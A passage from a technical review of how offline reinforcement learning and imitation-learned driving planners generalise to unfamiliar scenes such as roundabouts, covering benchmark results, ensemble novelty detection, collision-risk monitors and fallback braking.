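The gradient of the Bellman error also contains the factor $x(s)$, so it is zero too. This means $v_a$ keeps its random starting value, however large the weight of the penalty. At a roundabout, where $x$ is 1, that random number becomes part of the action's value.

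### The first roundabout

Suppose traffic keeps right, and a policy trained only on right-angle junctions reaches a roundabout where it needs to take the exit on the left. It should give way to cars coming from the left, then steer right and follow the circle anticlockwise. The table shows made-up values from the simple critic, first at a familiar junction with a gap in the oncoming traffic, then at the roundabout for two random initialisations.

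| | Familiar junction | Roundabout, first set | Roundabout, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer left | 8 | 8.5 | 3 |
| Wait | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Steer right | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |

With the first set, the car turns left into the circle and meets the traffic head-on. With the second, it waits even when there is a gap. Codevilla and colleagues trained two cloned policies that differed only in their random seed, and the policies failed in much the same two ways in a new town.

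A deep network's output is less arbitrary than this, because it also depends on features that the roundabout shares with familiar junctions, such as give-way lines and crossing traffic. But this similarity can lead to a worse choice. At the right-angle junctions, drivers who wanted to go left almost never steered right, so CQL lowered the value of steering right. If the critic generalises from those junctions to the roundabout, it also assigns a low value to steering right there, even though that is the only correct manoeuvre.

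The policy network, or actor, has learned to steer left when the route goes left at a junction, so it will probably do the same at the roundabout. Keeping it close to the behaviour policy does not help, because the log has no examples of drivers at a roundabout. Kumar and colleagues estimate the behaviour policy by dividing the number of times drivers took an action in a state by the number of times the state appears, which at the roundabout is zero divided by zero. BCQ's generative model would still propose some actions, but it would have no roundabout data to base them on, and they would probably be the same ones it proposes at an ordinary junction.

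In an unfamiliar scene, both methods rely on a guess about what the drivers would have done. Offline reinforcement learning also relies on a guess about the values of actions, which may correct the first guess or reinforce it. The theoretical bound of order $|S|H/N$ reflects the same problem, since it comes from states about which the log gives neither method any information.

### When every value is low

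A more pessimistic critic might give every action at the roundabout a low value. That sounds safer, but the policy chooses by comparing actions. If the critic lowers all values in state $s$ by the same amount $c(s)$, then

$$\arg\max_a\left[Q(s,a) - c(s)\right] = \arg\max_a Q(s,a)$$

Subtracting 100 from the values 8, 5 and 1 gives −92, −95 and −99. Turning left still has the highest value, so the car still turns left. If the critic lowers the values of some actions more than others, the ranking can change. But the size of each reduction then depends on how often drivers took that action elsewhere, which doesn't show how dangerous it is at a roundabout.

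There may also be no action that is always safe. Stopping before entering a roundabout is usually harmless, but stopping inside one or on a motorway is not. An engineer could program the car to do something else whenever the critic gives every action a low value, but this also happens in familiar emergencies, when the car needs to act quickly. Detecting an unfamiliar scene therefore requires a separate signal, such as disagreement between the models in an ensemble.

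Pessimism does not teach the car to avoid unfamiliar streets. Backups use only next states from the log, so training does not push the critic to lower the value of an action that leads somewhere unfamiliar. Such avoidance might help before the car reaches an unfamiliar street, but not in a new town, where every street is unfamiliar.

Guo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their CARLA tests, in which CQL drove timidly in a new town. They argue that avoiding overestimates of an action's value is not enough, and that a driving policy must also learn to adapt to important traffic situations in new scenes.

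### Cloning against cautious methods in new environments

*The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mediratta, You and colleagues, 2024) tested how well offline methods cope with new environments. The main test used Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games with program-generated levels. Levels of the same game differ in layout and appearance but are scored the same way. For each game, the researchers trained policies on a million recorded steps from 200 levels, tuned them on 50 others and tested them on 100 more.

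They compared cloning with BCQ, CQL, IQL and two transformer methods, including Decision Transformer. On recordings of an expert agent, cloning scored highest on both the training levels and the new ones. The researchers then mixed in recordings of an agent that scored half as much as the expert. Cloning still did best on the new levels, even though this change should have favoured methods that use rewards.

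The other methods also scored lower than cloning on the training levels, so poor generalisation was only part of their problem. With the mixed data, all methods' scores fell by a similar amount from the training levels to the new ones. Caution about actions did not make the fall smaller, but it did not clearly make it larger.

Mediratta and colleagues also checked that their versions of the algorithms worked. When they trained and tested on one level with mixed data, offline reinforcement learning matched or beat cloning in most games. Its disadvantage appeared only when the data came from many levels. An agent trained by online reinforcement learning did better than all the offline methods on both training and new levels.

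Their second test was WebShop, a simulated online shop with more than a million products. The agent must buy an item that fits an instruction, such as a request for white waterproof speakers under a certain price. They trained the agents on human demonstrations for 398 instructions and tested them on 500 new ones. Cloning got a higher average score than BCQ and CQL. BCQ bought exactly the right item slightly more often on the training instructions, but cloning did so most often on the new ones. With longer training, all three methods improved on the training instructions and got worse on the new ones.

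### More data or more environments

Mediratta and colleagues then changed the amount of Procgen data and the number of levels separately:

| | Score on training levels | Score on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million to 10 million steps, always 200 levels | Rose slightly | Rose slightly |
| 200 to 100,000 levels, always 1 million steps | Changed little | Rose significantly |

A million steps is an average of 5,000 per level across 200 levels, but only ten across 100,000. The larger number of levels still gave better results on new levels, both for cloning and for the offline reinforcement learning methods.

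The size of this benefit is uncertain because the researchers also trained a new expert for each number of levels. An expert trained on 100,000 levels may have habits that generalise better than those of one trained on 200, so some of the improvement could have come from the offline methods copying better demonstrations.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give a theoretical reason why the number of environments matters. They analyse methods that apply pessimism separately to the data from each environment. Leaving out constants, the expected loss in new environments is at most

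$$\sqrt{\frac{\log \mathcal{N}}{n}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Gamma_i$$

where $n$ is the number of training environments and $\mathcal{N}$ measures how many different policies the learner can choose from. $\Gamma_i$ is the uncertainty about what happens in environment $i$ when the car follows the best policy. More data from the same environments can reduce the second term, but halving the first takes four times as many environments.

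Wang and colleagues also show that a learner can misestimate the value of actions if the recordings are not labeled by environment. In their example, the merged data make two actions look perfect because each appears only in the environment where it works, but each is worth 0 on average across both environments. A third action is worth 0.5 on average but looks worthless because it was recorded only in the environment where it fails.

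They suggest that this may explain why CQL can generalise worse than cloning. In their example, however, a cloned policy would do hardly any better, because it would mostly copy the same two actions. The problem also disappears if the state identifies the environment. Adding the city to a driving policy's input might help in cities from the log, but it would not help the policy choose actions in a new one.

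### Unfamiliar states in a familiar place

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, found that even in a familiar environment, a policy's performance depends heavily on how it acts in states missing from the data. They trained policies offline with IQL on six simulated robot tasks, including mazes and a kitchen, then let them continue learning by acting. Throughout this second stage, they measured how far each policy $\pi$ was from an expert policy $\pi^*$:

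$$\mathbb{E}_s\left[(\pi(s)-\pi^*(s))^2\right]$$

Park and colleagues calculated this error for states from the training data, states from held-out recordings and states that the policy reached itself. In many of the tasks, performance improved as the error fell in the states that the policy reached, while the other two errors stayed flat. They conclude that offline methods may already choose well in states like those in the data, and that researchers should pay more attention to what policies do in other states. The error is an imperfect measure, because a policy can differ from the expert and still act well, but it predicted performance better when calculated for the states that the policy reached.

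These states were in the same mazes and kitchen as the training data, so the experiment is about covariate shift. It is still relevant to scene shift, because a policy that is unprepared for unfamiliar parts of one maze is unlikely to be prepared for a different maze.

Park and colleagues improved performance on many tasks by adjusting each action while the policy was running:

$$a \leftarrow a + \beta\,\nabla_a Q(s,a)$$

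This moves the action in the direction that raises the critic's value estimate, and $\beta$ sets the step size. It can work if the critic generalises better than the actor. But at the roundabout, the critic's estimate may be highest for steering left, and the adjustment would then turn the wheel further in the wrong direction.

They also found that data from a noisier expert often gave better results, because the noise took the expert to more states. But Tarazona Rodriguez (2024) explains the limits of noise in *Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, using a small world of four connected rooms. Random actions can take the agent to any reachable position, but they never move the walls. Likewise, a driver who makes random errors at right-angle junctions will produce many examples of recovering from errors, but none of driving through a roundabout.

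In that bachelor's thesis, cloning scored higher than IQL in both familiar and new rooms, whichever policy had collected the data. IQL also did badly in the rooms it had trained on, so the result is weak evidence about generalisation. When the agent started from new positions, cloning kept about 40 per cent of its score, while IQL kept about 80 per cent of a much lower score with mixed data.

### Not knowing which rules apply

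A policy may receive all the relevant information about a new scene without having learned to interpret it. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that limited training makes such a scene *partially observed*, as if part of the state were hidden.

They illustrate this with a game in which an agent has to name the item of clothing in a picture. The agent keeps guessing until it is right and gets a reward of −1 for each wrong guess. During training, it learns the correct answer for every picture, so the best policy on those pictures always gives the same answer to the same picture. Suppose a new picture is a coat with probability 0.6 and a shirt with probability 0.4. A policy that always answers "coat" will be wrong forever in 40 per cent of cases. With a discount of 0.9, its expected return is 0.4 × (−10) = −4. A policy that guesses "coat" first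 and then "shirt" has an expected return of −0.4.

Standard reinforcement learning produced the first kind of policy. The second kind had no advantage in training, because the first guess was always right.

Ghosh and colleagues formalise this by treating the new environment as one of many that fit the training data $\mathcal{D}$. A policy's expected return is then the average over those possible environments $\mathcal{M}$:

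$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M}}\left[J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)\mid \mathcal{D}\right]$$

They prove that the best policy for this average may choose an action that is not the best in any of the possible environments. A driving example might be a junction with unfamiliar markings, where it's equally likely that the car has priority or that the others do. The rewards here are made up:

| | Car has priority | Others have priority | Average |
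|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 1 | −10 | −4.5 |
| Wait | −2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Creep forward and watch | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Creeping forward is the best action when the driver doesn't know the rule, and only then. A log from drivers who knew the local rules will therefore mostly show them going or waiting. Cloning would copy this, and CQL would also lower the estimated value of creeping forward because it was rare in the log. A log may need to include drivers who were unsure of the road, as well as more roads.

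Adding random behaviour does not solve the problem in general, because the right amount depends on how uncertain the policy should be. Ghosh and colleagues instead trained four linked policies on overlapping sets of Procgen levels. Their method beat a standard online algorithm on new levels in three of four games and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 training levels in a maze game, the standard algorithm got worse on new mazes as it trained and ended up below the untrained policy.

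### Does pessimism itself make generalisation worse?

Reducing pessimism would not necessarily help in new scenes. *Generalization in offline RL* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2026) shows that the pattern of pessimism can matter more than its strength. Suppose a junction looks the same from the north and the east, so the right decision is also the same. If drivers in the logs braked early more often from the north than from the east, CQL may assign early braking a different value for each direction. The critic may then apply this false difference to new junctions.

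Weltevrede and colleagues prove, for very wide networks and under strict assumptions, that even extreme pessimism need not harm generalisation if it treats equivalent situations alike. Milder pessimism can do much more harm if it treats them differently. They tested this with a simulated two-jointed arm that had to reach the centre of a circle. Training used four positions around the circle, and testing used others. The table shows the average test score, where 1 is about the best possible. The top row shows the most by which the critic underestimated values in training.

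| Strength of pessimism | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same pattern in equivalent positions | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Different patterns | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.23 |

The researchers chose the pattern in this experiment, but in offline learning it comes from the data. Driving logs cover places and directions unevenly. When the researchers trained IQL on expert data from only one position, it scored 0.49. Training the policy to respond consistently to rotated copies of the data raised the score to 0.98.

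This only works for symmetries the designer knows about. Rotating a right-angle junction gives another right-angle junction, and mirroring a road where traffic keeps right gives one where traffic keeps left, but neither produces a roundabout.

### When rewards do help

Rewards can help in a new scene if they teach the critic something that is also true there. A car 15 metres away and closing at 5 m/s will arrive in three seconds in any town. A penalty based on time to collision therefore encourages the critic to use distances and speeds, while a cloned policy might learn to brake at a particular landmark. At the roundabout, a policy that has wrongly turned left might at least brake for the cars coming towards it. But the critic can also learn to use local cues, such as landmarks, if they predict rewards in the log.

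Recovery skills can also help if the scene has not changed much. A policy that has learned to return to the centre of its lane can probably do so in a slightly narrower lane or a sharper bend. At the roundabout, though, the same skill might return the car to the centre of the wrong lane.

Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found better results for learning from rewards than Mediratta and colleagues did. They trained teams of agents to move goods in a warehouse, gather food, connect points on a grid and fight simulated battles. The data came from every stage of an online agent's training, so they included poor and expert play. The table shows average scores on new tasks, with standard errors. A score of 1 equals the online agent's score. Oryx is an offline reinforcement learning method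 designed for teams.

| | Warehouse | Food | Connecting | Battles | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 0.415 ± 0.050 | 0.797 ± 0.030 | 0.775 ± 0.004 | 0.88 ± 0.01 | 0.718 ± 0.027 |
| CQL | 0.620 ± 0.066 | 0.562 ± 0.029 | 0.668 ± 0.018 | 0.89 ± 0.027 | 0.697 ± 0.024 |
| Oryx | 0.587 ± 0.054 | 0.803 ± 0.026 | 0.852 ± 0.002 | 0.73 ± 0.012 | 0.752 ± 0.023 |

An offline reinforcement learning method came first in each column, but the lead was clear only in the warehouse and connecting tasks. CQL did worse than cloning overall, and Oryx did worse than cloning in the battles. The comparison also favors offline reinforcement learning because it sets the better of two such methods against only one cloned policy.

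Hidaoui and colleagues suggest that their results differ because Mediratta and colleagues used only expert data. That can't be the whole explanation, since cloning also did better with Mediratta and colleagues' mixed data. But those data came from just two agents, one expert and one weaker, so the results may differ because Hidaoui and colleagues' data covered a wider range of good and bad play.

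The two studies agree about the value of variety. In the warehouse, more data from the same tasks barely improved performance on new ones, while training on several tasks instead of one made it about 5.4 times as high. Hidaoui and colleagues explain this with a bound on how much the policy loses in a new environment compared with the best policy there:

$$\text{loss} \le \varepsilon + 2L\,d$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the policy's largest loss in any training environment, $d$ is the distance from the new environment to the most similar training one, and $L$ is how quickly a policy's return can change with distance. If $\varepsilon = 2$, $L = 1$ and $d = 3$, the loss is at most 8. Adding a training environment at a distance of 1 would lower this bound to 4.

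The distance between two scenes depends on what happens after each action and how much reward it earns. Two streets that look alike can therefore be far apart by this measure if traffic keeps right in one and left in the other. Hidaoui and colleagues warn that their assumption of gradual change may fail when the structure of a task changes abruptly.

Another option is to train the policy in a model of the environment learned from the recordings. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) reports that this beat other offline methods on new levels in all seven Procgen games tested. For driving, a model learned from recordings of right-angle junctions would also have to extrapolate to predict traffic at a roundabout.

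### From games to roads

The games may make generalisation look easier than it is on the road. In Procgen, the same program generates the training and test levels, so a new level is usually another combination of familiar parts. The guarantee from Wang and colleagues also assumes that new environments come from the same source as the old ones. A log from San Francisco is not a random sample of the world's roads, and all its junctions follow local rules, however many it contains.

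In other ways driving may be easier. A planner that receives a map does not have to work out the road layout from pixels, and a large log contains far more variety than 200 game levels. How much that variety helps depends on what changes in the new place. A thousand junctions in one city provide many examples of road layouts but only one of which side of the road to use.

Variety in the training data probably matters more than quantity in driving too. Codevilla and colleagues found that ten times as much data from one CARLA town made a cloned policy worse in a new town and weather. Cloning's lead over offline reinforcement learning is less likely to carry over to driving, because that lead depended on the dataset and also appeared on Procgen's training levels. World on Rails, which learned from rewards, held up better than imitation in a new town and weather, although it also had a model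 of the car and exact maps for computing its rewards.

The three reinforcement learners in *DriveVLM-RL* rarely completed a drive in unseen CARLA towns, so rewards may help little when the roads change a lot. The method with the lowest success rate also crashed at the lowest average speed, 4.9 km/h compared with about 11 km/h for the other two, so some of its caution may have carried over to the new towns.

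## Can a planner notice that a scene is unfamiliar and act safely in it?

A planner can sometimes detect an unfamiliar scene by comparing the outputs of several models trained on the same recordings. The models should agree on scenes that the recordings cover well and may disagree on others. In simulation, planners that account for this disagreement handle unfamiliar roads better than a single model does. On real driving data, however, the same method could hardly distinguish new cities from familiar ones, and newer detectors still miss many failures or raise frequent false alarms. Even with reliable detection, the planner would still need a way to choose a safe action.

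### Robust imitative planning

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, proposed robust imitative planning (RIP). It is a form of imitation learning. RIP trains an ensemble of networks that have the same design but start from different random values and learn from different random samples of the recordings. Each network learns how likely an expert would be to follow a given path in a given scene. If $x$ is what the car observes and the path $y$ consists of the positions $s_1, s_2, \dots$, network $k$ gives the path the log-likelihood

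$$\log q_k(y|x) = \sum_t \log p_k(s_t \mid s_1,\dots,s_{t-1},x)$$

A higher value means that the path looks more like expert driving. RIP measures disagreement by the variance of this value across the networks:

$$u(y) = \mathrm{Var}_k\left[\log q_k(y|x)\right]$$

To choose a path, the planner combines the networks' scores into one and adds a term that favours paths ending near the goal. Filos and colleagues tested using either the lowest score or the average. The planner then adjusts the path step by step in the direction that raises the combined score, and a controller turns the final path into steering, throttle and braking.

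Suppose a car reaches its first roundabout and three networks score two plans, with both plans equally good for reaching the goal:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Worst | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A: turn left into the circle | −1 | −1 | −9 | −3.67 | −9 | 14.2 |
| Plan B: wait at the entry | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | 0 |

Averaging selects plan A, while the worst-case rule selects plan B. Averaging is still fairly cautious, because one very low log-likelihood can outweigh several high ones. If network 3 gave plan A a score of −11 instead of −9, plan A's average would be −4.33 and both rules would select plan B. The pessimistic critics in ICDP, which subtract the standard deviation from the average, would select plan B with either score.

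If all three networks wrongly give plan A a score of −1, both rules pick it and its scores have zero variance. This can easily happen because all three were trained on the same right-angle junctions. Plan B's scores also have zero variance, although every network scores it as unlike expert driving, so an alarm based on variance would not go off if the planner chose it.

### Results on unfamiliar roads

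Filos and colleagues built a benchmark called CARNOVEL to test planners on roads unlike those in their training data. All the planners learned from CARLA's autopilot in Town 1. The tests used turns that were not right-angled, a busy town, hills and roundabouts, with ten drives per route. A drive succeeded if the car reached its destination without an infraction.

The table shows the percentage of successful drives. The deep imitative model (DIM) plans with a single network, and RIP combines several networks of the same kind. LBC is the imitation method that World on Rails later outperformed.

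| Planner | Abnormal turns (7 routes) | Busy town (11 routes) | Hills (4 routes) | Roundabouts (5 routes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBC, camera | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 20.0 ± 13.5 | 50.0 ± 0.0 | 8.0 ± 11.0 |
| LBC, exact positions | 2.9 ± 6.4 | 65.5 ± 7.6 | 5.0 ± 11.2 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| DIM | 74.3 ± 11.3 | 47.1 ± 14.5 | 70.0 ± 10.5 | 20.0 ± 9.4 |
| Ensemble, best score | 68.6 ± 9.0 | 50.9 ± 20.6 | 75.0 ± 0.0 | 6.0 ± 9.7 |
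| RIP, average score | 84.3 ± 14.2 | 64.5 ± 23.3 | 97.5 ± 7.9 | 38.0 ± 6.3 |
| RIP, worst score | 87.1 ± 14.2 | 62.7 ± 5.2 | 87.5 ± 13.2 | 42.0 ± 6.3 |

Worst-case planning beat DIM on all four sets of roads. Success depended heavily on how the planner combined the scores from its several networks. When it chose paths by the most favourable network's score, it succeeded only 6 per cent of the time at roundabouts.

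LBC failed at every roundabout even when it received exact positions, so better perception alone would not have been enough. Filos and colleagues note that LBC and DIM had both succeeded almost every time when moved from Town 1 to Town 2. That standard test was therefore a poor predictor of their performance on a new road layout.

Filos and colleagues call the ± figures standard errors, but they match the standard deviation between ten rounds of tests. For example, a planner that completes two of the five roundabout routes in nine rounds and three in the tenth would score exactly 42.0 ± 6.3. RIP probably succeeded on much the same routes each time, and if so, its lead over DIM is roughly one more route out of five. The lead is unlikely to be due to luck in individual drives, but five routes are too few to show how well RIP handles roundabouts in general.

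Worst-case planning wasn't always better than averaging. On hills, averaging succeeded in 39 of 40 drives and worst-case planning in 35. Under the worst-case rule, one poorly fitted network can make the planner reject a good plan, and Filos and colleagues suggest softer rules for such cases.

Another version of the planner chose from 64 typical autopilot paths instead of adjusting a path freely. It ran 20 times as fast and drove as well in familiar scenes, but noticeably worse in unfamiliar ones. The autopilot had never driven around a roundabout, so its typical paths may not have included a suitable one.

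### Asking for help before a crash

Filos and colleagues also tested whether disagreement could warn of a crash. They collected 50 scenes in which each planner crashed and looked at its uncertainty four seconds earlier, when a car travelling at 15 m/s would still be 60 metres from the collision. They found that RIP's variance was useful as a warning but the likelihood from DIM's single network was not. They do not report a false-alarm or miss rate, so we can't tell how often the warning would interrupt a safe drive.

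Their adaptive version, AdaRIP, hands control to an expert when the variance of the chosen plan exceeds a threshold. It then adds the expert's driving to its data and updates the networks during the drive. Like DAgger, it collects examples from states the policy itself reaches, but it collects them only when uncertainty is high. The researchers set the threshold on separate validation data to keep missed warnings at a chosen level.

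On the hardest CARNOVEL tasks, AdaRIP succeeded more often as it received more demonstrations. Filos and colleagues acknowledge that it may need many demonstrations and may forget what it learned earlier. The demonstrations came from CARLA's autopilot, which could respond at once, whereas a person in the car or a remote operator would need time to understand the situation. The method also fails when all the networks favor the same wrong plan, because the variance stays too low to trigger a request for help.

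### Planning with learned dynamics

An ensemble can also predict what would happen after an action. *UMBRELLA* (Diehl, Sievernich and colleagues, 2021) used this idea for offline reinforcement learning. Its planner has two versions of each of three networks, trained on recorded driving. A dynamics model predicts the next state and reward, a cloned policy suggests actions, and a value function estimates the rewards beyond the end of the plan.

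The planner deals with two sources of uncertainty. The first is that other drivers may behave in several ways even in a familiar scene, so the dynamics model takes a random input that represents one possible behaviour. The planner keeps that input fixed during an imagined drive, on the assumption that drivers do not change their style from moment to moment. The second is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, and the two versions of each network are meant to capture it.

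At each step, UMBRELLA imagines up to 300 short drives by adding noise to the cloned policy's actions. It then averages the imagined actions at each point of the plan, with more weight on drives that have a higher predicted return:

$$a^*_t = \frac{\sum_n e^{\kappa R_n} a_{n,t}}{\sum_n e^{\kappa R_n}}$$

Here $a_{n,t}$ is the action at time $t$ in imagined drive $n$, $R_n$ is that drive's predicted return, and $\kappa$ controls how strongly the planner favours drives with higher returns. With $\kappa = 0.5$, a drive with a return of 4 gets 7.4 times the weight of one with a return of 0. If the higher-return drive brakes at 2 m/s² and the other holds its speed, their weighted average is braking at about 1.8 m/s². The car carries out only the first action before planning again.

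UMBRELLA does not explicitly penalize uncertainty. It averages the rewards predicted by the two versions of the model, so their disagreement does not count against a plan. A pessimistic variant, UMBRELLA-P, uses only the imagined drives from the version that predicts the lower total return.

Diehl and colleagues tested both on recordings of a busy highway and on a left turn across traffic in CARLA. MBOP is an earlier planner of the same kind that predicts a single future. The table shows the percentage of successful drives.

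| | Highway | CARLA junction, familiar starts | CARLA junction, new starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MBOP | 50 | 27 | 20 |
| UMBRELLA | 60 | 63 | 43 |
| UMBRELLA-P | 53 | 50 | 53 |

The pessimistic variant did better when the starting positions were new, but its lead was only 16 successes to 13 in a CARLA test of 30 scenarios. The junction was the same one as in training, so the experiment tests unfamiliar starting states more than an unfamiliar scene. It can't show how either planner would drive in a new town.

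The cloned policy was a very weak baseline. It stopped at the junction and never set off again, which Diehl and colleagues attribute to causal confusion. The CARLA data also contained no collisions, and planning for the worse of two models gives little protection if neither has learned how bad a crash is.

### Ensembles on real driving data

*Shifts* (2021) is a large test of whether ensembles recognise real scene shift. Its dataset comes from the self-driving cars of Yandex, a Russian technology company. *Shifts* adapted RIP to predict where other vehicles would go and trained it on recordings made in Moscow without rain or snow. The final test mixed similar recordings with others made in Tel Aviv or Ann Arbor, or in rain or snow.

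They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar scene gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50 per cent. In the final test, RIP scored between 50.9 and 52.8 per cent, and an ensemble of five networks did no better than one network.

The new scenes made prediction harder. One ensemble's average error rose from 1.03 metres in familiar scenes to 1.30 metres in new ones, but its uncertainty did not distinguish the two. The researchers suggest that the future was highly uncertain in familiar scenes too. A driver at a junction may turn either way in Moscow or Tel Aviv, and this uncertainty may hide the uncertainty caused by a new city.

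*Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) gets better results on the same data with a different signal. It starts from a trained prediction model and adds a network that predicts the second half of a vehicle's recorded movement from the first half. Because the second half has already been recorded, the car can calculate the prediction error as it drives. The novelty score is the size of the error's gradient at the network's last layer, which shows how strongly the network's internal representation would have to change to fit the recorded movement.

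This score reached an AUROC of 71.0 per cent, compared with 56.8 per cent for the best earlier method tested. The prediction error was barely better than chance, at 51.0 per cent. An AUROC of 71 per cent is still low for a safety alarm. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar scenes followed bell curves of equal width, an alarm that sounded in 5 per cent of familiar scenes would detect only about 19 per cent of unfamiliar ones.

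Detecting novelty also differs from detecting danger, since a new town may contain many easy streets and a planner can crash on a familiar one. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well different signals predict that a plan will lead to a collision. The researchers trained five versions each of two camera-based planners and used the distance between the ends of the planned paths as a measure of disagreement. This measure had an AUROC of only 60 per cent for one planner and 63 per cent for the other. All five versions of a planner may plan to drive into the same car, or they may disagree harmlessly about how fast to drive on an empty road.

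### False alarms and missed failures

Xiong and colleagues got better results by training a small network, RiskMonitor, to recognise plans that end in a collision. Its stronger version uses the planner's internal representation of the scene, the planned path and the predicted movements of other road users. On nuScenes, its AUROC was about 90 per cent for all four planners tested.

False alarms were still frequent. At one every two minutes, RiskMonitor detected 34 to 54 per cent of dangerous episodes, depending on the planner. It detected 71 to 84 per cent at one false alarm every 30 seconds. An episode counted as dangerous if the plan came within a metre of another road user, which happened every 26 to 45 seconds across the four planners. The recordings totalled only 50 minutes, which is too short to measure how the monitor would perform at a more practical rate, such as one false alarm an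 hour.

The monitor also depends on the planner's perception. In 11 to 21 per cent of the collisions, the planner had not detected the object it would hit. At a 10 per cent false-alarm rate, the simpler version of RiskMonitor caught these collisions less often than the others. Xiong and colleagues warn that the monitor itself may work less well on unfamiliar driving.

Sima, Chitta and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur*, looked for uncertainty within a single planner, Hydra-MDP, which scores 8,192 possible paths. They sort a selection of those paths into five directions, from sharp left to sharp right, add up the scores for each direction and turn the totals into shares $p_i$. The uncertainty is the entropy of those shares:

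$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i \log p_i$$

$H$ is zero if one direction has the whole score and $\log 5$, or about 1.61, if all five have equal shares. The researchers treated a value above 0.8 as a warning that the plan would score zero, for example because it led to a collision.

The warning caught 62.8 per cent of such failures. Its accuracy was 73.6 per cent, and failures made up 15.6 per cent of the test, which implies a false alarm in about 24 per cent of the cases without a failure. About a third of the alarms were therefore correct. If 1 per cent of cases led to failure, with the same detection and false alarm rates, about 39 out of 40 alarms would be false.

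A detector can reduce false alarms by waiting for more evidence. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) builds on CUSUM, a standard method that adds up signs of change over time and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. If each step adds 0.5 and the threshold is 5, the alarm comes after ten steps. Raising the threshold to 10 prevents more false alarms but doubles the delay.

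In its tests, the average delay was 8.2 steps when the detector was given the type of change in advance and 12.4 when it was not, while the false-alarm rate stayed stable. At ten steps a second, a 12.4-step delay would last 1.24 seconds, during which a car at 15 m/s would travel almost 19 metres.

Detection rates can also change when conditions do. *RESCUE* (2026) tested alarms for policies that control robots rather than cars. One alarm was set to sound in 5 per cent of successful validation runs, but its false-alarm rate in the tests was 26.5 per cent. High detection scores could also be misleading, because every failed run lasted until the time limit and a detector could score well partly by recognising long runs. Correcting for this reduced one simple detector's AUROC from 97.9 to 63.7 per cent.

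### Acting on an alarm

An alarm signals that the current plan may be wrong but doesn't identify the right one. In CARNOVEL, RIP's alternative is the path its networks score as most acceptable, and those scores still depend on what the networks learned in Town 1. Other systems switch to a *fallback*, a manoeuvre prepared for emergencies.

Sima and colleagues tested a fallback that replaced a doubtful plan with the most similar of 20 paths that were usually safe. It increased the share of cases without an at-fault collision from 98.4 to 99.7 per cent. But the car made very little progress along the route, and its score for progress fell from 86.5 to 8.2 out of 100.

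This drop is much too large to be consistent with the detection results. At the rates given above, alarms would affect about 30 per cent of cases, and even if the car stopped in all of them, its progress score should stay above 55. The fallback must have taken over far more often in this test, so the test probably overstates how much a well-adjusted fallback would reduce progress.

Sima and colleagues instead adjust the planner slightly while it drives so that its scores become less spread out. This raised the overall score from 90.3 to 92.6 and kept progress at 85.9. In one roundabout, the planner first chose to turn left into oncoming traffic, but it turned right after the adjustment. Its average score in seven roundabout scenes rose from 32.6 to 76.5, compared with 96.4 for the human drivers. However, the test was open-loop. The adjustment also makes the planner more confident without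 showing it the right answer, and it could not correct a plan that was already confidently wrong.

The simplest fallback is to stop. Xiong and colleagues gave the planner UniAD a rule to brake to a standstill when the monitor predicts a collision, and tested it in NeuroNCAP's emergency scenarios. The table shows collision rates in per cent.

| | Stationary vehicle | Vehicle from the side | Vehicle approaching head-on |
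|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD alone | 36.6 | 70.0 | 85.2 |
| Braking on alarm, simpler RiskMonitor | 6.0 | 30.0 | 43.6 |
| Braking on alarm, stronger RiskMonitor | 0.6 | 14.8 | 55.6 |

Braking nearly eliminated collisions with stationary vehicles but helped much less with vehicles approaching head-on. Suppose two cars are 80 metres apart and driving towards each other, each at 10 m/s, so they would meet in four seconds. If one brakes at 6 m/s², it stops after about 8 metres. The other car still reaches it after about seven seconds unless its driver brakes or steers away. Stopping delays the crash and makes it less severe, but avoiding it may require moving aside.

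Unnecessary braking can also cause a crash. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s on a motorway, 30 metres apart, and a false alarm makes the front car brake at 6 m/s². If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the cars would need to start at least 45 metres apart to avoid a collision. NeuroNCAP cannot measure this risk, because all its scenarios are emergencies.

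Diehl and colleagues saw a related problem in highway driving. UMBRELLA-P avoided risk by changing lanes less often, but cars that replayed their recorded motion without reacting to it sometimes hit it from behind. Log playback exaggerates this danger, but staying in the lane was not automatically safe.

A fallback also needs enough time to work. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) analysed 30 cases in which a simulated car failed despite a monitor. The fallback started in all 30 but did not prevent the failure, and the monitor was late or missed the problem in only nine. Dense traffic and tightly placed checkpoints left the car little room to recover. *RESCUE* found that the alarms it tested came after the last chance to recover in more than half of the runs where both times could be determined. That chance often passed early, so a faster alarm might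 not have saved every run.

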